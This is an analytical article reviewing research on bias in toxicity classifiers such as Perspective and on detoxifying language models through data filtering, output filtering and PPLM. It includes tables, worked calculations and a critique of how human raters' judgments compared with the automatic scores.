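1. Abusive comments often target minority groups, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are more common in toxic comments than in others. Annotators who don't know AAE also label harmless AAE as toxic.
2. A classifier trained on these labels learns to use identity terms and features of the dialect as signs of toxicity, because they help it predict the labels.
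3. The detoxification method carries this association over to the language model. Comments labelled non-toxic contain too little AAE and too few identity terms, so fine-tuning on them teaches the model to expect less of both. PPLM and GeDi steer each sentence away from them, and output filtering rejects continuations that contain them.
4. The detoxified model produces these words less often and tends to change the subject when a prompt contains them. Where the method alters the model's probabilities, perplexity on such text also rises. Stronger detoxification makes the effect larger.

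The experiment did not test this explanation directly. A direct test would have repeated the experiment with corrected labels to see whether the gaps narrowed. Xu and colleagues point out that several very different methods produced the same pattern, which suggests that the cause lies in the data those methods shared.

*Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of the text filters in image generators, compared the effect of dialect with that of a similar amount of random typing errors. Some dialects changed the filters' results substantially, but Indian English and the typing errors made almost no difference. Difficulty with unfamiliar English, another possible explanation for classifiers' errors, would not by itself produce that pattern. The evidence for the first two steps comes mainly from two earlier studies, one of identity terms and one of dialect.

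### Identity terms in Wikipedia comments

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied the problem at Jigsaw itself in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". A later Jigsaw presentation lists similar errors by a naively trained model, which gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a score of 0.82 and "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation" a score of 0.52.

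The researchers traced the errors to how often identity terms appeared in toxic comments. "Gay" was in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic. If the same was true of the training data, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (3% × 9.6% ÷ 0.5%). The last column below applies this calculation to other terms. The results are approximate because the published frequencies are rounded.

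| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Implied share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.1% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

Labelling every comment that contains the word "gay" as toxic would therefore be right more often than not. A better classifier would use the rest of the sentence, but this one had too few harmless examples to learn the difference. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, an audit of Perspective's training data found that raters had correctly labelled most comments with terms for race, religion and gender as toxic. The Wikipedia figures are less extreme for most terms, though Perspective's training data also included comments from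 news sites.

To measure the bias, Dixon and colleagues inserted 51 identity terms into template sentences, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". This produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. A classifier without this bias would wrongly flag harmless sentences at the same rate whatever the term. The researchers measured the departure from that ideal by adding up the differences across all terms:

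False positive equality difference = Σ | FPR − FPR<sub>t</sub> |

Here FPR is the share of all harmless examples that the classifier flags, and FPR<sub>t</sub> is the share for one term *t*.

The researchers then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia, chosen to give the most affected terms a normal balance of toxic and non-toxic examples. This removed less than a third of the measured bias. The total difference fell from 74.1 to 52.9, while adding the same number of random passages raised it slightly, to 77.7. With 51 terms, the total for one classifier could not exceed 51, so these figures are probably totals over the ten copies trained of each version. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to 10. The classifier's overall accuracy hardly changed. The method only helps with terms that someone has put on the list.

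### Annotators and African American English

Dialect is a harder problem because the labels themselves can be wrong. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday", a harmless equivalent in African American English, at 0.95.

The researchers examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, and estimated each tweet's dialect with Blodgett and colleagues' model. The probability of African American English (AAE) had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.36 with "abusive" in the larger one. Removing any single word from the analysis left almost all of the correlations intact, so they did not depend on one slur.

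Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The first wrongly flagged 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive White-aligned tweets. The second wrongly flagged 26.0% of inoffensive AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of inoffensive White-aligned tweets. The first classifier also missed 7.9% of the White-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled offensive or hateful, but only 1.1% of such AAE tweets. These figures treat the crowdworkers' labels as correct. If a worker wrongly labelled an AAE tweet offensive and the classifier agreed, the prediction counted as correct, so the true rate of false alarms on AAE tweets was probably higher.

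The researchers also ran a test that did not depend on the dialect model, using the classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey. The first classifier labeled tweets by African American users "offensive" about 1.5 times as often as tweets by White users. This gap could in principle reflect real differences in how people write on Twitter, but the researchers assumed that it does not.

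Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators were part of the cause by asking new crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

| Information shown with the tweet | Could offend someone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
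| Dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Context clearly changed the ratings, although dialect information had no statistically significant effect on whether workers themselves were offended. The experiment does not prove that the lower ratings were correct. The instructions told the second and third groups that certain words are harmless when Black speakers use them, so some workers may have followed the hint. About three-quarters of the workers were White, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes later research in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

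The remedy depends on the cause. Adding harmless sentences containing "gay" can correct a skewed sample whose labels are accurate, but adding AAE text labelled by the same kind of annotators would repeat the labelling error.

Perspective's own scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections, but at only 0.06 in a random sample of tweets. The labelled collections contain far more offensive language than ordinary Twitter, so their correlations are a poor guide to how often a Perspective-based filter would wrongly remove ordinary AAE.

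Newer systems have similar biases. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services, including Perspective and OpenAI's, and found that they often relied on identity terms to predict hate speech. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) gave 19 large language models 20 messages, each in standard English and in AAE. Eighteen of the models rated the AAE versions as toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. So using a language model to label training text, as some developers now do, does not by itself remove the dialect problem.

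Results are less consistent for reward models, which score a language model's answers during later training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that all 17 reward models tested preferred standard English to AAE produced by automatic rewriting rules. On pairs written by people, including Groenwold and colleagues' tweets, only six preferred standard English, while nine preferred AAE.

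### Filtering by the likelihood of harmful phrases

In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), Ngo, Raterink and colleagues at the AI company Cohere tried to filter training text without a toxicity classifier. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 366 gigabytes of web text, including C4. They then wrote "trigger phrases" that expressed views they wanted to remove, such as "Black people are inferior to white people." They appended each phrase to the opening text of every document and calculated the probability the model assigned to the phrase. A high probability suggested that the document expressed similar views. After applying a blocklist, they removed documents for which any phrase's probability exceeded a set threshold, leaving a corpus 3.7% smaller than the original.

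This method avoids labels from annotators who misread AAE, but it makes many other mistakes. Eleven Cohere employees read samples of the documents marked for removal and of those to be kept. They judged only 9.4% of the documents marked for removal harmful, compared with 0.7% of those to be kept, and 83% of the documents marked for removal entirely harmless. Another 5.9% explained a sensitive subject or argued against harmful views, compared with 0.8% of those to be kept. A page criticising racism shares much of its vocabulary with a racist one, so a racist phrase can be fairly probable after either. With the phrase "Antifa is anti-American", the method removed a newspaper's rules for keeping reader comments civil and free of hateful material.

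The team trained 355-million-parameter models on the versions of the corpus and used Perspective to score 5,000 texts from each model. The table also gives the models' accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

| Training | Maximum toxicity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 0.93 | 68.0% |
| Blocklist only | 0.88 | 62.2% |
| Blocklist and trigger phrases, from scratch | 0.78 | 67.5% |
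| Blocklist only, then fine-tuned on text filtered both ways | 0.80 | 61.9% |

Fine-tuning lowered toxicity almost as much as training from scratch did, which is evidence against Gehman and colleagues' suggestion that toxic examples are especially hard to unlearn. It is unclear why using both filters restored the accuracy lost with the blocklist alone, since the second filter only removes more documents. Ngo and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

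Ngo and colleagues used trigger phrases to select the documents to remove and used Perspective only to score the results, so the fall in toxicity is less circular than if they had filtered with Perspective. Most of the documents they removed had low Perspective scores. But the model's toxicity scores could still have fallen because it wrote less about race and politics, since Perspective gives overly high scores to some of the words those subjects require. Ngo and colleagues did not measure their models' performance on AAE or on harmless text about identity groups, so their experiment does not show whether the method avoids the damage that Xu and colleagues found.

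## DeepMind's filtered models and their lower toxicity scores

The two filters in Ngo and colleagues' experiment together removed 3.7% of the training text. Welbl and colleagues, whose paper appeared in September 2021, filtered more heavily, removing 15% of C4's documents with their mildest filter and 78% with their strictest. They trained a model from scratch on each version of the corpus. Their results bear on whether a model that never saw toxic documents would still write toxic text, a question that Gehman and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment had left open.

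### The standard model and its three filtered versions

The standard model, trained on all of C4, is a Transformer-XL, a design that can carry over information from earlier parts of a text. It has 1.4 billion parameters, about 11 times as many as the small GPT-2. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 256 text sequences each and took about five days on 128 processor cores.

Welbl and colleagues scored C4's documents with Perspective and made three smaller corpora by dropping every document that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. They trained one model on each, with the same design and number of training steps as the standard model. A model that goes through a small corpus many times can start to memorise it, but the researchers looked for signs of this and found none. One training run used about 77 million sequences, roughly the number of documents in the smallest corpus, so there would have been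 little repetition if a sequence held about one document.

### What the thresholds removed

Only 0.6% of C4's documents, about 2.2 million, reached the usual toxicity threshold of 0.5, partly because the blocklist had already removed many pages with swearwords and slurs. All three filters removed these documents, but they were a very small part of what each filter removed. The paper gives the number of documents kept, and the last two columns of the table are calculated from that number and the 0.6%.

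| Threshold | Documents kept | Documents removed | Share of removed documents scoring below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 311 million (85%) | 54 million | 96% |
| 0.1 | 209 million (57%) | 156 million | 98.6% |
| 0.05 | 78 million (22%) | 287 million | 99.2% |

By the same counts, about 36% of C4's documents scored between 0.05 and 0.1, 28% between 0.1 and 0.2, and 14% between 0.2 and 0.5. The median page scored a little under 0.1, so the strictest filter removed typical pages as well as offensive ones. The sentence "I saw him yesterday", which Sap and colleagues reported as scoring 0.06, would have exceeded that filter's limit.

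Scores this low are almost no help in judging whether a text is toxic. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) had five trained annotators judge each of 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election. The tweets were spread evenly over the range of Perspective scores. A tweet with a score of about 0.7 had only a 20% chance of being called toxic by a majority of annotators. The annotators judged nearly all the low-scoring tweets to be harmless. They disagreed a good deal about the rest, with one marking 12 of the 1,000 tweets as toxic and another marking 103.

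Web pages are longer than tweets, so a page with a low score may still contain a rude passage. This is more likely if Perspective's 501-character limit already applied and DeepMind submitted whole documents, because the filter would then have scored an average C4 page on roughly its first quarter.

Welbl and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are well below the 0.7 to 0.9 advisable for moderating comments. The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, a moderation tool built on Perspective, rejects comments scoring above 0.8 by default.

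A low threshold may also undo some of Jigsaw's work to reduce bias in Perspective, which according to Welbl and colleagues concentrated on the upper part of the scale. If a correction lowered the score of a harmless sentence about gay people from 0.8 to 0.3, that would be enough for a moderator who reviews comments above 0.8, but a filter set at 0.2 would still remove the sentence. Gehman and colleagues had warned in 2020 that filtering with Perspective could reduce the amount of text by African American authors in training data.

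### How the filtered models scored

The table gives the probability of toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, with the expected maximum toxicity in brackets. Welbl and colleagues copied the figures for GPT-2 from the original study.

| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 33% (0.44) | 48% (0.51) | 88% (0.75) |
| Standard model | 16% (0.35) | 44% (0.47) | 87% (0.72) |
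| Filtered at 0.2 | 9% (0.30) | 28% (0.40) | 63% (0.58) |
| Filtered at 0.1 | 11% (0.32) | 20% (0.36) | 56% (0.55) |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 4% (0.24) | 17% (0.33) | 41% (0.47) |

The strictest filter cut the probability of toxicity by more than half in all three settings. On toxic prompts, the improvement is probably larger than the fall from 87% to 41% suggests, because the measure scores each prompt by the worst of its 25 continuations, which hides differences between high rates. If flagged continuations were spread evenly over the prompts, the share of continuations flagged would have fallen from about 7.8% to 2.1% on toxic prompts and from 2.3% to 0.7% on non-toxic ones.

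A stricter filter did not always give a lower score. Without a prompt, the model trained on text filtered at the stricter threshold of 0.1 had a probability of toxicity of 11%, compared with 9% for the model filtered at 0.2. Its expected maximum toxicity was also higher. The researchers found the same pattern when they generated new, longer texts from both models, so chance in sampling is unlikely to explain it. But with only one model per threshold, this and other small differences in the table could still come from chance variation between training runs.

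The mildest filter achieved more than half of the total reduction in each setting, and it removed every document that counts as toxic by the usual standard. The strictest filter removed another 233 million documents, none of which scored above 0.2, and the models' toxicity scores mostly kept falling. Some of those documents may have contained rude passages that the whole-page score did not reflect. The stricter filters must also have made subjects and words that Perspective associates with insults rarer in the training text, which can lower a model's score without making it more polite. The experiment did not include a model trained on text filtered at 0.5, which would have helped separate the effect of toxic documents from that of mild ones.

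Filtering the whole corpus did somewhat better than fine-tuning. DeepMind's mildest filter gave figures similar to those of Gehman and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-2 (9%, 23% and 59%), and its strictest filter gave lower ones, although the two studies used different models and different text. The remaining toxicity cannot be due only to models failing to forget earlier toxic text, because DeepMind's most strictly filtered model was trained on no documents scoring above 0.05 and still produced flagged text on 41% of toxic prompts.

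The difference between GPT-2 and the standard model also depended on the prompt. Without a prompt, GPT-2's probability of toxicity was about twice as high, but on toxic prompts the two models were almost equal. Welbl and colleagues attribute the unprompted difference to the training text, because 4.3% of documents in GPT-2's training text scored 0.5 or more, against 0.6% in C4. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models also differ in size and design, and Gehman and colleagues had scored GPT-2's output a year earlier, possibly with another version of Perspective.

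### Filtering the output and steering with PPLM

Welbl and colleagues also tested two methods that act while a model is generating text. For output filtering, they took BERT, an older Google language model often used for classification, and trained it to recognise toxicity on Civil Comments, the Jigsaw collection that Xu and colleagues had used. Its target was the fraction of annotators who had called a comment toxic, and it classified 96.8% of held-out comments correctly. The procedure is short:

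1. The language model writes a continuation, and BERT scores it.
2. If the score is below 0.01, the program returns that continuation and stops.
3. Otherwise the model tries again, up to four times in total.
4. If all four continuations score 0.01 or more, the program returns the one with the lowest score.

The other method was PPLM, the steering technique that had given the lowest scores in Gehman and colleagues' study. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) describes it as combining an unchanged language model with a separate classifier for some desired attribute:

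*p*(*x* | *a*) ∝ *p*(*x*) *p*(*a* | *x*)

Here *x* is a text and *a* is the attribute of being non-toxic. The language model gives *p*(*x*), the probability of the text, and the classifier gives *p*(*a* | *x*), the probability that the text is non-toxic. A text is likely under the combination only if it is both plausible and, according to the classifier, non-toxic.

Computing this for every possible text is infeasible, so PPLM approximates it one token at a time. Before each token, a small classifier estimates toxicity from the language model's hidden state, the numbers the model computes as it processes the text so far. The program then shifts those numbers in the direction that lowers the estimate, with a penalty for moving far from the model's original predictions. DeepMind's version repeated the shift 15 times per token. PPLM is slow, so DeepMind tested it on only 10,000 of the roughly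 100,000 prompts. Gehman and colleagues needed 14 seconds for each PPLM continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for ordinary GPT-2.

| Training text and method | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, PPLM | 5% | 25% | 76% |
| C4, output filtering | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| C4, output filtering and PPLM | 1% | 3% | 23% |
| Filtered at 0.2, output filtering | 1% | 2% | 16% |
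| Filtered at 0.1, output filtering | 1% | 2% | 13% |
| Filtered at 0.05, output filtering | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Filtered at 0.05, PPLM | 1% | 9% | 37% |
| Filtered at 0.05, output filtering and PPLM | 0% | 1% | 8% |

Output filtering alone scored lower than the strictest training-set filter, 31% against 41% on toxic prompts and 5% against 17% on non-toxic ones. Retrying works well when most continuations are harmless. If 8% of continuations were toxic and BERT's labels always matched Perspective's, all four attempts would be toxic only about 0.004% of the time. The 31% must therefore come largely from prompts that nearly always lead to flagged text, and from continuations that the two classifiers label differently.

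On toxic prompts, PPLM lowered the standard model's probability of toxicity only from 87% to 76%, much less than even the mildest training-set filter did. It did better without a prompt, cutting the probability from 16% to 5%. Welbl and colleagues call both methods highly effective in every setting, which overstates PPLM's effect on toxic prompts.

For a developer choosing a threshold, the most relevant results are those that combine training-set and output filtering. The mildest training-set filter with output filtering reached 16% on toxic prompts and 2% on non-toxic ones, far below the strictest training-set filter alone, while keeping 85% of the documents instead of 22%. With output filtering still in place, moving from the mildest training-set filter to the strictest halved the figure on toxic prompts and changed the others by at most a percentage point. Training-set filtering is done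 once, but an output filter can require the model to generate four continuations for every one it returns, and it has no effect when someone runs the model without it.

With all three methods together, the probability of toxicity was 8% on toxic prompts, 1% on non-toxic prompts and, after rounding, 0% without a prompt. In their summary for DeepMind's website, Welbl and colleagues report a 6-fold reduction on toxic prompts and a 17-fold reduction on non-toxic ones, compared with the best earlier result. They add that the zero suggests "we have exhausted this metric".

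The earlier result was GPT-2 with PPLM, at 49% and 17%. Those figures came from only ten continuations per prompt, so a comparison at 25 continuations would probably have shown a larger reduction. The 17-fold figure is also sensitive to rounding, because a reported 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, making the reduction anywhere from 34-fold to 11-fold. PPLM contributed little to either headline figure, since the strictest training-set filter with output filtering had already reached 8% and 1% without it. PPLM did slightly lower the expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts, from 0.28 to 0.25.

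### The test repeated with longer continuations

A limit of 20 tokens leaves word fragments and often gives too little context for a judgement. Welbl and colleagues therefore repeated the test with continuations of up to 100 tokens, dropping any unfinished sentence at the end.

| Training text and method | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 12% | 37% | 86% |
| Filtered at 0.2 | 3% | 13% | 51% |
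| Filtered at 0.1 | 8% | 6% | 43% |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 0% | 4% | 24% |
| C4, output filtering | 0% | 2% | 29% |
| C4, PPLM | 3% | 22% | 80% |
| Filtered at 0.05, PPLM | 1% | 3% | 35% |
| Filtered at 0.05, output filtering | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Filtered at 0.05, output filtering and PPLM | 0% | 1% | 8% |

Most toxicity figures fell, even though longer texts give a model more room to write something offensive. Perspective may score an insult lower when ordinary sentences surround it, and trimming removes stray fragments. The researchers changed the length and the trimming at the same time, so the results do not show which mattered more.

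Welbl and colleagues describe the findings as similar overall, and training-set filtering does lower the scores in both versions, but the ranking of the methods changes. The strictest training-set filter now scored lower than output filtering on toxic prompts, 24% against 29%, whereas with short continuations it had scored ten percentage points higher. Adding PPLM to the strictest filter now raised the probability of toxicity on toxic prompts from 24% to 35%. The researchers ran PPLM on a tenth of the prompts, but if they chose that tenth at random, the smaller sample would not explain the 11-point gap. The ranking therefore depends on details of the test that are unrelated to how polite a model is.

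### One classifier as filter and judge

Gehman and colleagues had used Perspective to select the prompts and label them toxic or non-toxic, and DeepMind used it to filter the corpus and score the continuations. Because the prompts come disproportionately from sentences with high Perspective scores, the test concentrates on the kind of text that the filter removes. Filtering and evaluating with Perspective were both fairly common. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed research on Perspective and counted 29 papers that filtered training text with it and 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

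DeepMind's researchers trained BERT to filter model outputs so that Perspective would not both filter and score them. They mention that BERT could filter the training text too, but they used Perspective there to match the automatic test. Perspective's mistakes in filtering the training text could therefore improve a model's score.

Output filtering used BERT to select continuations and Perspective to score them. The scores still fell sharply, so the improvement does not depend on one classifier scoring its own selections. This is only a partial check, because BERT was trained on comments that Jigsaw had collected and had people label for toxicity. PPLM's classifier was also trained on Jigsaw data, comments released for a public competition. If annotators mislabelled harmless comments in the same way in each collection, all the classifiers could share the resulting errors.

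A crossed design would have given a better estimate. One model would have been trained on a corpus filtered with Perspective and another on a corpus of the same size filtered with BERT, and both classifiers would have scored both models. If each model received lower toxicity scores from the classifier that had filtered its training text, the difference would indicate how much of the gain came from that classifier's particular errors. Errors common to both classifiers would still go undetected. This would have required at least one more pretraining run of about five days.

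Seven of the ten researchers returned to the subject the following year in *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor et al., 2022), which lists several ways in which scoring a language model differs from Perspective's intended use. Jigsaw built the classifier to protect readers who might leave a discussion, while many tests of language models are about harm to the people a text describes. Perspective also scores a passage without the text that came before it. Rauh and colleagues give the example "I launched experiments with a bug in them. They should all be killed." The second sentence is alarming only when read without the first. RealToxicityPrompts sends Perspective only the continuation, so a harmless ending of this kind can raise a model's toxicity score.

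Such errors matter more as the scores fall. If Perspective wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless continuations as toxic, that alone could account for the 17% toxicity score on non-toxic prompts under the strictest training-set filter.

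## What human raters made of the lower scores

DeepMind's strictest training-set filter cut the probability of toxicity by more than half, as measured by Perspective. Welbl and colleagues treated such scores as a cheap first indication and wrote that the benefits must ultimately be "defined by human judgement", so they paid people to rate the models' output. The raters found the filtered models less toxic on average, but when filtering was strong, they judged most of the texts with very high Perspective scores to be harmless.

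### How the study worked

For each model or combination of methods, the researchers prepared 300 continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a quarter of them following toxic prompts. Each continuation had at most 100 tokens and stopped at the end of a sentence. After about an hour of training, 49 contractors on Google's internal labelling platform rated the continuations, with at least three contractors rating each one.

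Raters saw both the prompt and the continuation, and were instructed to judge only the continuation, but in the context of the prompt. For example, praise for a people's folk songs is not toxic, even if the prompt calls that people stupid. But the words "in nice houses" are toxic when they complete a sentence about what poor people don't deserve. RealToxicityPrompts scores continuations without their prompts, so it misses this kind of toxicity.

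Raters could answer "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" or "not sure". The researchers discarded the "not sure" answers, about 1% of the total, and averaged the rest, counting both toxic answers as 1 and "not toxic" as 0. A text that one rater in three called toxic scored 0.33.

Very few texts in a random sample of a filtered model's output would have had high Perspective scores. The researchers therefore sorted the texts into four bands by the Perspective score of the prompt and continuation together, and oversampled the upper bands.

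| Perspective score | Share of rated texts | Texts out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.25 | 35% | 105 |
| 0.25–0.5 | 35% | 105 |
| 0.5–0.75 | 15% | 45 |
| 0.75–1 | 15% | 45 |

Each model's average rating was weighted to undo the oversampling. If 1% of a model's continuations fell in the top band, the 45 texts from that band would together count for 1% of the average. The average depends heavily on the 105 texts in the lowest band. If that band held 90% of a model's continuations, one text there that every rater called toxic would raise the average by almost 0.01.

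### How far the raters agreed

The researchers measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.49 for the standard model's texts and 0.48 for all the texts, so raters disagreed about half as often as they would have by chance.

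This level of agreement is normal for toxicity. The five trained annotators in Vidgen and colleagues' study of tweets scored 0.37 on a similar measure, Fleiss' kappa. In *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026), three games researchers labeled 100 messages from the video-streaming site, and their average agreement was 0.55 on another such measure, Cohen's kappa. The study's language model agreed with them about as well, at 0.53. Some newer classifiers agree more closely with human labels. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.72 between GPT-5.4-mini and human reference labels. These figures come from different texts and formulas, so they are only roughly comparable.

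Many disagreements between raters in DeepMind's study came from cases the instructions did not settle. Raters did not know whether toxicity included neutral reports of war and crime, quotations of toxic text, sarcasm, discriminatory political opinions or rudeness towards Nazis. They also had no rule for sexual material, which many products would exclude but which is not necessarily rude. One continuation was a report that people more than 1.5 km away had heard a motorbike strike and kill a man. Three raters called it not toxic, two called it toxic and two were unsure.

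The work was also unpleasant. In surveys during the project, 62% of the annotators said at least once that it affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic language did. This is one reason researchers can't use people instead of a classifier for every test.

### Lower average ratings and more false positives

Raters were more likely to judge the standard model's texts toxic when Perspective gave them higher scores. Across model settings, the average human rating also generally fell as the average Perspective score fell. In their summary for DeepMind's website, Welbl and colleagues describe the improvement in automatic scores as "largely matched" by human judgement. Their paper plots the averages but gives no figure for how much the human ratings fell.

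Human raters agreed with Perspective much less on the continuations it scored above 0.75. The average Perspective score of these texts stayed at about 0.85 in every setting, but their average human rating fell with stronger detoxification and ended near zero. After strong detoxification, most of the texts that Perspective scored as very likely to be toxic were false positives.

The most extreme result is based on only three texts, all the researchers found for the top band when they combined all three methods (the strictest training-set filter, output filtering and PPLM). The other settings should have had about 45 texts each, enough to show a large change but too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely.

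Welbl and colleagues also measured how closely each classifier's ranking of the texts matched the raters' ranking. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. BERT is the classifier they had trained to filter outputs.

| Setting | Perspective and raters | BERT and raters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Filtered at 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
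| Filtered at 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Standard model, output filtering | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Filtered at 0.05, output filtering | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Standard model, PPLM | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Filtered at 0.05, output filtering and PPLM | 0.49 | 0.60 |

With 300 texts per setting, chance could easily move a correlation by 0.1 in either direction. The correlation fell from 0.49 for the standard model to 0.30 with the strictest filter, and to 0.17 with output filtering added. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

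Output filtering probably lowers the correlation because it removes continuations that BERT classifies as toxic. The remaining texts with high Perspective scores are therefore mostly ones that BERT classified as non-toxic. BERT matched the raters better than Perspective did in nearly every setting, so Perspective likely scored many of these texts too high.

PPLM is the exception, since using it alone raised Perspective's correlation with the raters to 0.59. PPLM did little to lower toxicity on toxic prompts, so the standard model with PPLM still produced plenty of toxic text for Perspective to identify correctly. With all three methods together, the correlation was 0.49 for a different reason. Only three texts in that sample scored in the top band, so it contained hardly any of the high-scoring texts on which Perspective was usually wrong.

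Some of the disagreement between Perspective and the human raters existed before any filtering. Within the top band, Perspective's scores for the standard model had a correlation of 0.65 with human ratings after toxic prompts but −0.11 after non-toxic ones. With the strictest filter, the correlations were 0.13 and −0.33. Each correlation is based on a small part of a 45-text band, and correlations tend to be lower within a narrow range of scores. Still, after non-toxic prompts, there is no sign that raters found texts scoring 0.95 more toxic than texts scoring 0.8, even for the standard model.

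### Why flags are wrong more often when toxic text is rare

A classifier's flags become less reliable when toxic text becomes rarer, even if the classifier itself does not change. Suppose that it flags 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If *q* is the share of texts that are toxic, the share of its flags that are correct is

0.8*q* ÷ (0.8*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*))

The table applies this to 10,000 texts.

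| Share of texts that are toxic | Toxic texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 5% | 400 | 95 | 81% |
| 2% | 160 | 98 | 62% |
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 0.5% | 40 | about 100 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 100 | 7% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all the texts in each row are harmless, but the number of correct flags falls from 800 to 8. If a filter succeeded, most of the remaining flags would therefore be wrong, and human raters would agree with the classifier less often.

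A classifier can also rank texts well and still give misleading scores. In Vidgen and colleagues' sample of tweets, a Perspective score of 0.7 meant only a 20% chance that a tweet was toxic. Yet given a random toxic tweet and a random non-toxic one from that sample, Perspective scored the toxic one higher about 90% of the time.

False positives among the remaining flags are therefore not evidence that the improvement was illusory. In the worked example, toxic text falls 20-fold, from 10% to 0.5%, but flags fall only about sixfold, from 890 to 140. If a classifier's error rates stay the same, false positives make a filtered model look worse than it is.

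That condition may not hold when the same classifier has filtered the training text, because the abuse it misses stays in the text. That abuse may then make up a larger proportion of the filtered model's toxic output, which would make the model look less toxic than it is.

The strictest training-set filter lowered Perspective's correlation with raters by 0.19 but BERT's by only 0.05, a drop small enough to be chance. This difference suggests that filtering with Perspective weakened Perspective's scores in particular, since rarer toxic text might be expected to lower both correlations. However, the researchers had chosen texts by their Perspective scores, which overrepresented Perspective's false alarms and not BERT's, so rarer toxic text would have lowered Perspective's correlation more anyway.

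### What the false positives contained

Many of the texts that Perspective flagged after filtering mentioned gay people. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the standard model's continuations and in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. For the model trained with the strictest filter, it appeared in 30.2% of those above 0.5. The share of flagged continuations containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

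This increase is consistent with a filter that removed most other flagged text but left flagged texts with the word "gay" about as common as before, so it does not mean that the filtered model wrote about gay people more often. If the total number of flagged texts fell sevenfold and the number mentioning "gay" stayed the same, their share would rise from 4.1% to about 29%. If flagged texts were spread evenly across prompts, the automatic scores for 100-token continuations imply a fall of roughly that size, about sevenfold on toxic prompts and elevenfold on non-toxic ones.

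One of the researchers read a random sample of 50 of these texts and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. With a sample this small, the true share of clear false positives could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 46%. The judgments of a single reader who knew the purpose of the study are weak evidence, but they suggest that at least a third of the flags were right. The paper's examples of false positives include a text recommending a city for "a gay and lesbian weekend break", which scored 0.80, and one about a proud member of the LGBT community, which scored 0.52.

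Other false positives had nothing to do with identity. Welbl and colleagues print seven high-scoring continuations from the model with the strictest filter and output filtering, and say that most are false positives. Five contain words whose first four letters spell a slur for Hispanic people: "spiciness" (in descriptions of a beer and a fruit drink), "spiciest", the violin technique "spiccato" and the species name "spiculatus". These five scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The paper does not mention this pattern. Perspective probably split unfamiliar words into pieces and gave the texts high scores because one piece matched the slur. The sixth text advertises a music program called "Idiot B+", and the seventh reports the viewing figures of a television series.

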